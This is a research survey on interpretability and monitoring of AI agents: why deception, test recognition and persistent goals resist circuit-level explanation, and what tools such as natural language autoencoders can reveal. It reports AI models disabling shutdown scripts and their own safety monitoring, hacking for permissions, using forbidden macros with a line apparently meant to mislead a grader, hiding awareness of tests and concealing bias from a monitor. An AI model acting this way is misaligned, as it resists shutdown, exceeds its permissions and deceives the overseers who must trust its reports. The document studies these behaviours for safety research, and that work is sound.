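A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it has to produce a token. It can get past this limit by writing down intermediate results. When Claude Opus 4.5 evaluates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, it computes each intermediate result in later layers than the one before. If it writes down "21", the next pass starts with that number in its input and has every layer available for the remaining steps. The written number is then part of the mechanism, so an explanation that covers only the layers would leave out how the result of one pass reached the next.

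For an agent, text also serves as memory. The web agent's prompt contains the task, the current page, the list of actions and a record of at most the last three steps, with the agent's thought, its action and a verdict on the result for each. The program that runs the agent rebuilds this prompt at every step and carries over no activations, so a subgoal formed five steps ago survives only if a more recent thought repeats it or the page makes it obvious. The prompt is therefore the first place to look for a stored subgoal. It is still unexplained how the agent decides what to write down and how it uses the record to choose its next action.

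Within one continuous piece of reasoning, attention heads read the vectors at earlier positions, which can hold information that the model never wrote. A sentence such as "Let me check the other file" might therefore help the model through its meaning, through what the model computed while writing it, or both. Researchers can separate these two effects by giving the same words to a fresh run, which has to recompute the vectors from the text.

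### Finding the sentences that matter

Suppose a coding agent writes: "The test fails on empty input. Perhaps the parser is at fault. No, the parser handles that case. I'll look at the loader." To find out how much the third sentence matters, researchers can keep the text before it, let the model write a different sentence there, and sample many continuations from each version:

importance of a sentence = | P(outcome with the original) − P(outcome with a replacement) |

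If the agent looks at the loader just as often without the third sentence, that sentence had little effect on the outcome. Merrill and Srivastava used a similar method to find where in a piece of reasoning deception becomes likely.

Two further methods use attention. Researchers can look for sentences that certain attention heads repeatedly attend to from much later in the text. They can also block all later tokens from attending to a sentence and measure how the predictions for each following sentence change, which shows which later sentences depend on it. Bogdan and colleagues applied all three methods in 2025 to reasoning models working on mathematics problems. The most influential sentences tended to set out a plan or backtrack from an earlier step, while sentences that carried out calculations usually had less influence.

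These methods are harder to apply to agents. Sampling a hundred endings to a mathematics problem requires only computing power. With an agent, each continuation also has to start from the same state of the environment, and a live website or a shared database may have no saved state to restore. Aghzal and colleagues mention new methods for attributing an answer to many tokens at once, but say that methods for failures spread over several steps remain scarce. Finding an influential sentence, like finding an influential list of buttons, also doesn't explain how the network turns it into an action.

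### Does the text show what the model computed?

A model's reasoning can affect its actions without accurately explaining why it chose them. In the grid-world experiments, borrowed reasoning affected what the model did, but the same model did not always act on its reasoning. In one case, it noted a wall and then moved into it.

The web agent's results suggest that a decision can begin before the written reasoning does. Aghzal and colleagues found that a probe on the prompt predicted the agent's mistakes beyond what it could tell from the page's difficulty, so the mistakes don't seem to arise entirely in the written thought. The thought still seems to affect the decision, since steering before it did not work as well as steering after it. That comparison is indirect because the steering vectors at the two points were different.

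Omissions from a model's written reasoning are easier to demonstrate. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint about a quarter of the time. Newer models also leave things out. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rarely mentioned evaluations that it could identify when asked.

The difficulty of a task probably affects how much of a model's reasoning appears in its text. A model can use a hint within a single pass without having to write about it. But a calculation with more dependent steps than the network can fit into one pass has to leave some trace in the text, because the model has nowhere else to store the intermediate results. An agent on a long task has to write down much of what it does, but it could make any single choice, such as whether to report an error, without explaining it.

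### Keeping a subgoal, noticing failure and changing course

Completing a long task depends heavily on recovering from mistakes. If a task has 100 dependent steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without an error in only 37% of attempts. To succeed half the time without correcting any mistakes, it could get at most about one step in 145 wrong. Agents that complete long tasks therefore either make very few mistakes or, more plausibly, notice and correct many of them. The same ability would let an agent with a harmful aim find another way to pursue it after someone blocked the first.

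In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the tasks got longer, planning and memory errors came to dominate. An agent might lose track of a constraint it was given at the start. In another kind of failure, an agent lacks permission to run a command but carries on as if the command had worked. A language model categorised the failures and agreed well with human experts on a sample of 40 runs. The tested models are now more than a year behind the best, so current agents may fail less often or in other ways. The categories also describe only behaviour. "Forgetting" could mean that the constraint had dropped out of the prompt, that no attention head retrieved it, or that the model retrieved it and gave it too little weight.

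In October 2026, OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for cases in which its agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have explained how a language-model agent keeps a subgoal over many steps, notices that an attempt has failed, or changes course. In November, Aghzal and colleagues wrote that the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings "remain largely unknown". They also point out that the field has no benchmark of agent failures with known causes, which researchers could use to check a proposed explanation.

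A mechanistic explanation of how an agent pursues a subgoal would have to identify what retrieves the subgoal from the record of the task and makes actions that serve it more likely, and what ends this influence once the agent has achieved it. Suppose an agent has to install a library before it can run a test. Its attention should return to the test after the installation succeeds, and editing the representation responsible for that return should make the agent stop after the installation or install the library again.

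To notice a failure, an agent must compare the result it expected with the one it got. The attention heads that register an out-of-date belief in Qwen2.5-14B might contribute, but nobody has tested them in an agent. The closest thing to a known mechanism for changing course is the way the Sokoban network erases the end of a failed path. The same approach would be harder to apply to a language-model agent, which may have part of its plan in activations and part in sentences it wrote many steps earlier.

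## Why are these harder to explain than copying, recall and arithmetic?

An agent's long task lacks almost everything that made the induction head easy to study. Most successful circuit studies concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, as Aghzal and colleagues point out, and the methods used in these studies depend on such tasks. A standard example is grammatical agreement, where "The key to the cabinet" needs "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" needs "are". The prompts differ in one word, each has a correct continuation, and the model produces it in a single pass. If activation patching between the two prompts changes the verb, the cause must be the number of the subject.

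The table compares the three better-understood tasks with four of the others on properties of this kind. The entries are rough judgements.

| | Copying | Factual recall | Addition | Recognising a test | Strategic deception | Persistent goal | Long task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do the tokens define it? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Is there a right answer? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | for the result only |
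| Can two prompts differ in one respect? | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | no | rarely |
| Does it happen in one pass? | yes | yes | short sums | sometimes | sometimes | no | no |
| Do small models do it? | yes | yes | yes | mostly from format | unclear | unknown | poorly |
| Do few components carry it? | in small models | no | in small models | apparently not | unclear | unknown | apparently not |

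Factual recall lacks just the last property in the table, yet researchers have only roughly localised it, so a single missing property can delay an explanation. Strategic deception and persistent goals lack several of the properties.

Knowing the right answer isn't enough to explain how a model recognises a test. Testers know which prompts are tests, but these usually differ from other prompts in wording as well as purpose, so it's hard to tell which difference the model is responding to.

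### "Deceive" may not name a part of the network

To say that a model deceives someone is to describe it in terms of what it believes and wants. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, call this an intentional description. Circuit research produces algorithmic descriptions, which set out the steps a system carries out. Angelou and Smith expect that even with many more results of this kind, researchers still could not build a reliable deception detector, because nobody knows how the two descriptions are related. They discuss several possibilities:

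- Simple correspondence: one variable in the network matches the intentional term. The refusal direction comes close to this for "the model has decided to refuse".
- Decomposition: the term covers several simpler capabilities, such as modelling what a user believes, and each of these may have its own variable.
- Redundancy: the network represents the same thing in several ways, for example depending on how someone words a question.
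- Tacit representation: nothing in the network matches the term, although the behaviour is real and regular.

The last possibility is the hardest to picture. A traditional chess program searches through many possible continuations before it moves. We can say that it knows one move is better than another, but no single variable stores this knowledge separately from the search. Smith and colleagues add that such a program might often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that the piece behind it can attack, without having a component for them. Angelou and Smith compare looking for such a component to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields, and then asks where the university is.

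The chess example illustrates a problem with detecting a behaviour more than with explaining it. The programmer can explain exactly why the program chose its move because they know the algorithm. Someone with only a record of the program's memory who searched it for a "discovered attack" variable would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the program could not play discovered attacks. Interpretability researchers have the same problem. When they search for a deception feature or a goal representation and find nothing, they can't tell whether the model lacks the capability or has it in a form that the search could not find.

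We don't yet know which of these relations holds, and the answer may differ between capabilities. Refusing sounds as intentional as deceiving, yet a single direction strongly influences it. Dividing strategic deception into four parts (truth, the listener's belief, advantage and selection) assumes that decomposition will work. Angelou and Smith also adopt this as a working hypothesis, and admit they have no clear research programme to offer if the important parts turn out to be tacit.

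### No answer key for beliefs and goals

Researchers could work out how a small transformer does modular addition partly because they knew what the network had to compute and could check a proposed method against the right answers. They have no such check for claims about what a model believes or wants.

Smith and colleagues describe the problem using a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions. Anyone who knows two of them can often work out the third. If a hungry dog ignores a covered bowl, it probably doesn't know there is food inside. This inference works because people have a fair idea of what animals want. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. If a model selling a used car tells the buyer that the car has no known faults, the model may know about the worn gearbox and want a higher price, or it may have lost track of the gearbox and want to be helpful.

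The usual way to choose between such explanations is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. But a model's beliefs depend heavily on its prompt. A new sentence about the buyer may give the model a reason to lie, as intended, or it may change what the model takes to be true, or prompt it to play a character. A person's actions can also reveal a lie, as when someone who claims to be broke buys a yacht. In a plain conversation, a model only produces text, and if it contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement reflects its belief. Agents that act on files or websites provide more evidence from actions.

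Smith and colleagues discuss a model from earlier work that shows how hard the labelling can be. Its developers trained it to summarise loan applications, with a reward that secretly favoured some nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might plan this concealment each time, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues lean towards a habit because the training was so narrow, but say that further investigation is needed.

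Researchers can try to get around this problem by training a known belief into a model with synthetic documents, but this sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible. To check whether it worked, they have to use the same methods they would use on any other model. They therefore know what they did to a model organism more reliably than they know what it came to believe.

### Steering can work on a feature the model barely uses

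Without an answer key, researchers often rely on steering. If adding a "deception" vector makes a model deceive, they may conclude that the vector is part of how the model deceives. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested this inference on a simpler behaviour, declining to answer a question because the model doesn't know enough.

Earlier researchers had found a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that is more active on names the model doesn't know. Che and Li repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unfamiliar people, films, cities and songs. The share of questions the model declined rose from 33% to 79%. The steering was very strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the activation itself at every token from the name to the end of the prompt.

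They then set the feature to chosen values at the last token of the name only. A value near the top of the range it takes on ordinary inputs raised the share by 1.5 points, which could be chance. The much higher value that the published steering reaches raised it by 12 points. Evidently, the model hardly responds to the feature unless its value is higher than any that occurs on ordinary inputs.

A better test exchanges natural values between matched questions, one about a name the model knows and one about a name it doesn't. Let D be how often the model declines:

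share installed = [D(known name, with the unknown name's value) − D(known name)] / [D(unknown name) − D(known name)]

share removed = [D(unknown name) − D(unknown name, with the known name's value)] / [D(unknown name) − D(known name)]

If the feature alone produced the difference between the two kinds of question, both shares would be 100%. Che and Li also tried directions calculated from average differences. In a model with only 70 million weights, they tried a set of 147 features for grammatical agreement, where D is the model's preference between two verb forms.

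| What the researchers exchanged | Installed | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement features, Pythia-70M | 95% | 95% |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| The published single feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |

The published feature therefore accounts for little of the behaviour it can steer so strongly, and both of its figures are compatible with zero. The test can give a positive result, since the agreement features pass it easily. So does a refusal direction, which raised refusals by 29 points when set to its average value on refused requests. A very large edit probably affects later computations that ordinary changes in the feature never affect.

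The Llama direction can almost produce the behaviour by itself, yet removing it changes very little. Other components may carry the same information and make up for the loss. Results for the refusal direction give some support to this. Removing it at one token and one layer lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. So a small effect from removing a direction in one place is poor evidence that the model doesn't use it.

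The same doubt applies to much of the evidence about test recognition, deception and personas, because it comes from steering at strengths that researchers chose. It applies less to the J-lens experiments, because most of them swap the amounts of two concepts already present in an activation. Researchers cannot yet use the better test on a persistent goal, because nobody knows how to find matched inputs on which the model does and does not have the goal.

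### Components that hide one another

Most searches for a circuit change one component at a time and rank the components by the effect. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, explain the weakness of this method with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so removing one throw at a time would show no effect from Suzy's, even though hers broke the bottle.

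For example, GPT-2 has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the name to the output, and a group of backup heads takes over if the name movers stop working. In one-at-a-time scoring, patching the backups lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.74 and patching the name movers lowered it by only 0.14, which wrongly ranked the backups as more important. When the researchers also held varying sets of later components at their normal values, so that these could not compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

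A little algebra shows how such errors arise. In Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the output Y depends on one component and on the rest of the network. Write 1 for a part that has its original activations and 0 for a part that has those of a different prompt, with the component first. The interaction between them is:

interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

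Researchers can measure a component's importance by removing it from a working run, which gives Y(1,1) − Y(0,1). They can also restore it in a failed run, which gives Y(1,0) − Y(0,0). The first quantity always equals the second plus the interaction. Suppose that Y is 1 when the model gets the answer and 0 when it fails:

| How the component and the rest combine | Effect of removing it | Effect of restoring it | Interaction |
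| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both measures give the same answer only in the last row. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past every component, so interactions are possible everywhere. Patching a larger set of components can also do less damage than patching a smaller one. In GPT-2 small, patching all 144 attention heads damaged performance on the name task less than patching only the 26 heads in the known circuit.

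This work also explains why matched prompts matter. The interaction can't be larger than the product of three things: how much the component changes between the two prompts, how much the rest of the network changes, and how nonlinear the later layers are. When two prompts are nearly identical, the first two are small, so the interaction is too. For grammatical agreement, where one word changes, GPT-2's attention heads ranked almost the same whether they were removed or restored (correlation 0.996). With less similar prompts, the correlation fell to about 0.51, and in larger versions of GPT-2 it was as low as 0.10.

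Honest and deceptive runs of an agent usually differ far more than any of these pairs do, so rankings of single components are least reliable for the behaviours that matter most to safety. A search for the components behind deception might find none that seems important because several compensate for one another, or it might identify a backup component as an important one.

The studies of factual recall and sycophancy found signs of such redundancy in larger models. But no study seems to have measured it the same way across a wide range of model sizes, so it is uncertain whether redundancy grows with scale.

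### Do simpler tasks and AI researchers solve the problem?

These capabilities may become easier to explain in a few years. Introspection also seemed hard to study until researchers reduced it to whether a model can detect a vector they injected, and the same approach might work for other capabilities.

Methods for finding circuits are improving too. *Slaying the Hydra* introduces JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of attention heads matter together instead of scoring each head alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes for a task that took 97 minutes with exact one-at-a-time patching, and the compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of heads. The gain in accuracy is modest so far. On a scale where 1 means that removing small sets of heads disables the task completely, it averaged 0.65 with standard settings, compared with 0.64 for the best one-at-a-time method. The five test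 tasks included copying, addition and grammatical agreement, and performance on each was measured by the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. JuntaLearner makes the capabilities on the left side of the table easier to explain, but it can't be applied to a persistent goal until someone supplies a right answer and matched prompts.

After researchers find a circuit, they still have to explain what its components do, and AI agents have begun to do some of this work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small circuits whose components had known functions. The agents looked at each component's activity, proposed a function and ran experiments to test it. The best agent put 79% of components in the right one of five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the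 most common category. The agents' written descriptions were less accurate, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. On a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, one agent correctly described 8 of 10 components. The stronger agents usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed. More of the failures came later, when they planned a poor test, wrote code that didn't run or could not decide on an answer.

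*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in September. Ten agents searched 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B for the one that best matched a given concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filings. The best agent's features distinguished the concept from similar text almost as well as features chosen by experts, scoring 92.9 out of 100 against 98.9. But when the evaluators used the agents' features to steer the model, the best score was 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts. The agents often misread their own measurements. More capable models generally did better (the benchmark ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with a general ranking of AI models), so future agents will probably narrow the gap.

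Agents have had mixed results explaining single features. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report that agents which test competing explanations improve on labels produced in one attempt. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that 38% of the explanations from a standard automated pipeline failed, but the agent they built to fix them scored no better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports no clear gain from giving agents activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations.

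It is also hard to judge whether an agent has explained anything. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), an agent analysed six circuits that people had already explained, and its conclusions matched theirs fairly well. But the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to have memorised at least one of the published analyses. The agent also did about as well when given a fixed set of results as when it designed its own experiments. Some of the published explanations were doubtful too. One paper had labelled a head a previous-token head, but the agent disagreed, and in a check on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

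If experts can be wrong about a single attention head, their agreement with a claim that a model has a hidden aim is weak evidence for it. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the field a "dream problem" for AI agents, because most experiments need only a model and some computing power. It also argues that automation won't advance the field unless evaluation becomes partly automatic. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. Agents are already useful for describing the parts. They are weakest at validation, which is also the step most harmed by the lack of known correct answers about a model's beliefs and goals.

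Simplifying a task makes validation easier, but it can also remove whatever made the capability hard to explain. Many benchmarks for circuit research start from transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct explanation is known. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured interactions between components in 129 of these transformers and found almost none in 99. A method could therefore do very well on such models and still fail on a trained network, where components interact. Khan and colleagues used versions retrained to resemble natural networks, which may reduce the problem.

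Researchers may study a simpler task in place of the behaviour they want to explain. For example, picking the altered word from a list of ten is easier for a model than noticing an aim of its own, and a model told to lie doesn't have to decide to lie. An explanation of the simpler task may be correct and still leave out the part of the behaviour that matters for safety.

Some of the obstacles look temporary. Better algorithms and cheap AI labour should help with interacting components, long runs and the number of parts. They help less with deciding what would count as finding a belief or a goal, because that requires researchers to agree on what to expect from a model that has one.

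Researchers can test whether a simplification has gone too far by reversing it in stages. In the used-car example, they could begin with a model that answers only "yes" or "no" when the buyer asks about faults, and vary only whether a lie would raise the price. If they find components that respond to the price, they could have the model write a full reply, then bargain over several turns, then run the whole sale as an agent, checking at each stage whether the same components still affect what it tells the buyer. The stage at which the components no longer affect this would show which part of the capability the simple version left out.

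## Can these capabilities be monitored without being explained?

Explaining a capability in stages takes time, and developers have to use the tools they already have to decide whether to release a model. Since late 2025, interpretability researchers have disagreed publicly about how much those tools need to be based on mechanistic explanations.

### Judging interpretability by results

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team says this goal still feels "far out of reach" and that very capable AI may arrive fairly soon. It recommends choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a proxy task for it on current models, and using whichever method does best on that task. Interpretability then becomes one safeguard among several. In *Our Pivot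 To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda says it won't solve safety by itself but has different strengths and weaknesses from other methods.

The main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers computed an evaluation-awareness direction from contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Researchers had hoped sparse autoencoders would find cleaner directions, but they did no better than this simple subtraction.

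So researchers discovered that the 0% score was unreliable, even though they had not explained how the model recognises a test. The 8% is harder to interpret. Some of it may be behaviour that the model had suppressed because it recognised the test, and some may come from the vector weakening refusals directly, as fixing the neurons did in QwQ-32B.

The team reached its position partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It says it learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful by making them reconstruct activations more accurately. The team learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few sparse autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

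Researchers can answer some questions about a model's behavior without access to its activations. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer with a script that would shut it down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This was a quick way to tell confusion from scheming, but it depends on the model writing readable reasoning.

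Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team acknowledges that a lie detector could get a top score on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. Good proxies are hardest to build for beliefs and goals, where researchers have no correct answers to check against.

### The case for full explanations

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares the choice to finding a bug in a program. A programmer can add print statements, which each give a little information about one run, or use a debugger, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. An explanation should help most when a model's behaviour fits more than one hypothesis, for example about whether it is scheming. Gao also expects future AI to look very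 different from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to foresee when it will fail.

Gao argues that ambitious interpretability work does get good feedback. For example, researchers can replace everything outside a proposed circuit with average values and check whether the model still does the task. There are stricter tests, and every current technique scores zero on the strictest. Gao sees this as room for measurable progress, but it also shows how far researchers are from full understanding.

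The best evidence for Gao's optimism comes from models built to be simple. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. Circuits for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well. The method doesn't yet explain models that people use, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls it "a very ambitious bet". Gao hopes it could produce a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which would then make GPT-2 easier to understand. Models at the level of GPT-1 and GPT-2 are far too weak for strategic deception or long tasks, so this approach would explain those capabilities late, if at all.

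One reply to Gao's post argues that full understanding is unattainable in principle. To be certain of any answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changes the answer, and the network contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. If the aim is only to have better-supported answers, the reply argues, it differs little from the pragmatic approach. Another reply supports Gao, arguing that developers who train a model until a monitor's warnings stop may teach it to avoid the monitor. Someone who understands the cause of the behaviour has a better chance of correcting it directly.

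Other advocates of understanding object to how the pragmatic approach judges methods. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), work on a model's internals is resource-intensive, and judging it against less demanding methods that need no such access favors whatever improves the score, whether or not it increases understanding. The company Goodfire says in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that researchers can make the most advanced systems understandable, but it leaves open whether they will do so before superintelligent models are in wide use. Timing is also the main practical disagreement with the DeepMind team, which says it can't rule out that ambitious work would succeed with enough time and doesn't want all of it to stop.

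### How a model learns to describe activations

The critique's main example of a tool that explains too little is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Its describer puts a single activation into words, and its reconstructor rebuilds the activation from those words alone. The training objective is to make the error small:

error = average of |h − rebuilt(description of h)|²

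To see how much of an activation survives the trip through words, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this error with that of always guessing the average activation:

share of variance recovered = 1 − error / (average of |h − average h|²)

A share of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one being read. At first the describer produces nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many texts. They trained the describer to write each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. This step alone recovered 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

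To improve on the summaries, the researchers needed another method, since nobody knows the correct description of an activation. The reconstructor can keep learning by ordinary regression, because its target is the original activation. The describer learns by reinforcement learning, with this reward for each description:

reward = −|h − rebuilt(description)|²

In the version for open models, the describer writes several descriptions of the same activation. Training then makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the describer's earlier behaviour helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs for three Claude models recovered 60% to 80% of the variance.

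The two models could in principle have developed a private code that hides information in the choice or order of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The share recovered fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The missing 20% to 40% could still include something important, because a small share of the variance can matter. The J-space, for example, accounts for little of the variance, yet multi-step reasoning depends on it.

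### What the descriptions revealed

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. But the NLA descriptions had referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to treat the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

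Another case looked like deception. The model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which the researchers take as a sign that it noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone. An attribution graph supported the finding that the model worked out the answer before calling the tool. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and the model attended more to its own earlier answer than to the tool's result.

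Descriptions of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, were more troubling. One of its training tasks prohibited macros, which are shortcuts for generating code. The model used one anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True` to its program. Its written output didn't explain the line, but the descriptions referred to a presumed grader that the line might mislead. If the descriptions are accurate, the model's behavior comes close to strategic deception, but they don't establish that the expected reward caused the model to write the line.

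NLA descriptions also showed signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 4% on ordinary coding sessions, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, and steering towards evaluation awareness raised it. The researchers recommend using the rate only for comparisons, because a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

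### The auditing benchmark

A stricter test is whether NLAs can help an investigator discover a secret that the researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate the model trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models. To succeed, the agent had to identify not just the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but their root cause, which was that the model had learned them as documented biases of reward models.

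| What the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA |
| --- | --- |
| No training data | It could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible |
| All the training data | It succeeded more often |
| Only the pretraining data, which included the false documents | No benefit, because searching the data already worked well |

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these conditions. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connects the biases. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of biases the agent found, so it helped mainly by revealing the idea that connects them.

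The describer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned from the same false documents. When it read an activation about chocolate, it might have added the link to reward models from its own training. However, an NLA that read a later layer often mentioned specific biases but never reward models. This counts against that explanation, because a describer relying on its training should have made the link there too. An auditor who had chosen only the later layer would therefore probably have missed the root cause.

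### Invented details

NLA descriptions often include false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records falsely listed "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" as a source mentioned in the text. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description tends to reduce the accuracy of the rebuilt activation more than removing a false one, but this difference is too unreliable for checking individual claims.

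The researchers could check these claims against the text. They can't check claims about what the model intends in the same way, and the error rates for the two kinds may differ. The describer is itself a language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain, which a linear probe has less capacity to do.

### Suppressing a warning

Mistakes about a feature's role matter more when developers act on them. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions, and a sparse autoencoder showed that features for security risks, unsafe code patterns and persistence after failure were active at the time. Suppressing the first two, which a developer might do to make the model safer, made it more aggressive. The proposed explanation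 is that the model had been using these features to recognise that an action was risky and hold back.

A feature that is active during bad behaviour may cause the behaviour, restrain it or merely register it. Any of these features is useful for monitoring, since it can alert someone to check the model's actions. Suppressing the feature helps only if it causes the behaviour. Emotion vectors in the same model were also misleading, because positive emotions tended to make destructive actions, such as deleting important data, more likely.

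Anthropic learned about the features' role by suppressing them and observing the result, without tracing a complete circuit. Suppressing features is safe in a test, where researchers can compare the model before and after. It would be much riskier to rely on what the features' labels appear to mean and build the same suppression into a released model.

### What an unexplained monitor can support

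The safest use of such a monitor is to find leads. In the cases of the Russian reply and the rigged tool, the description suggested a cause, and the researchers confirmed it by other means. False claims wasted some of their time, but they didn't have to rely on any unchecked description.

Monitors can also support comparisons, especially between two versions of a prompt given to the same model. Comparisons between two models are less reliable because the monitor may work better on one of them. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 recovered less of the variance than those for the two Haiku models, so a difference in how often the NLAs mention tests could come from the NLAs rather than the models.

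An unexplained monitor can't rule out a form of the behaviour that nobody has tested it on. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the kinds of lie that researchers have studied, and it flags nothing in a large set of transcripts. If the set contained five such lies, the chance of missing all of them would be:

(1 − 0.9)⁵ = 0.00001

If the five lies were of a new kind that the monitor catches only 5% of the time, the chance would be:

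(1 − 0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.77

The monitor flags nothing in either case, and without examples of the new kind of lie, nobody knows which calculation applies. The performance of deception probes already varies this much between datasets. The calculation also treats the five lies as independent, which probably overstates the chance of catching at least one, since a monitor that misses one lie of a new kind will probably miss the others.

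An explanation would help by showing which steps all forms of the behaviour share, so a monitor could watch those steps. It still might not rule out a second mechanism elsewhere in the network, the difficulty described in the sceptical reply to Gao.

### Could interpretability replace readable reasoning?

This question became urgent in September 2026. Until then, many developers had treated a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, as their best view of what it was doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) had recommended monitoring it, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect that opportunity.

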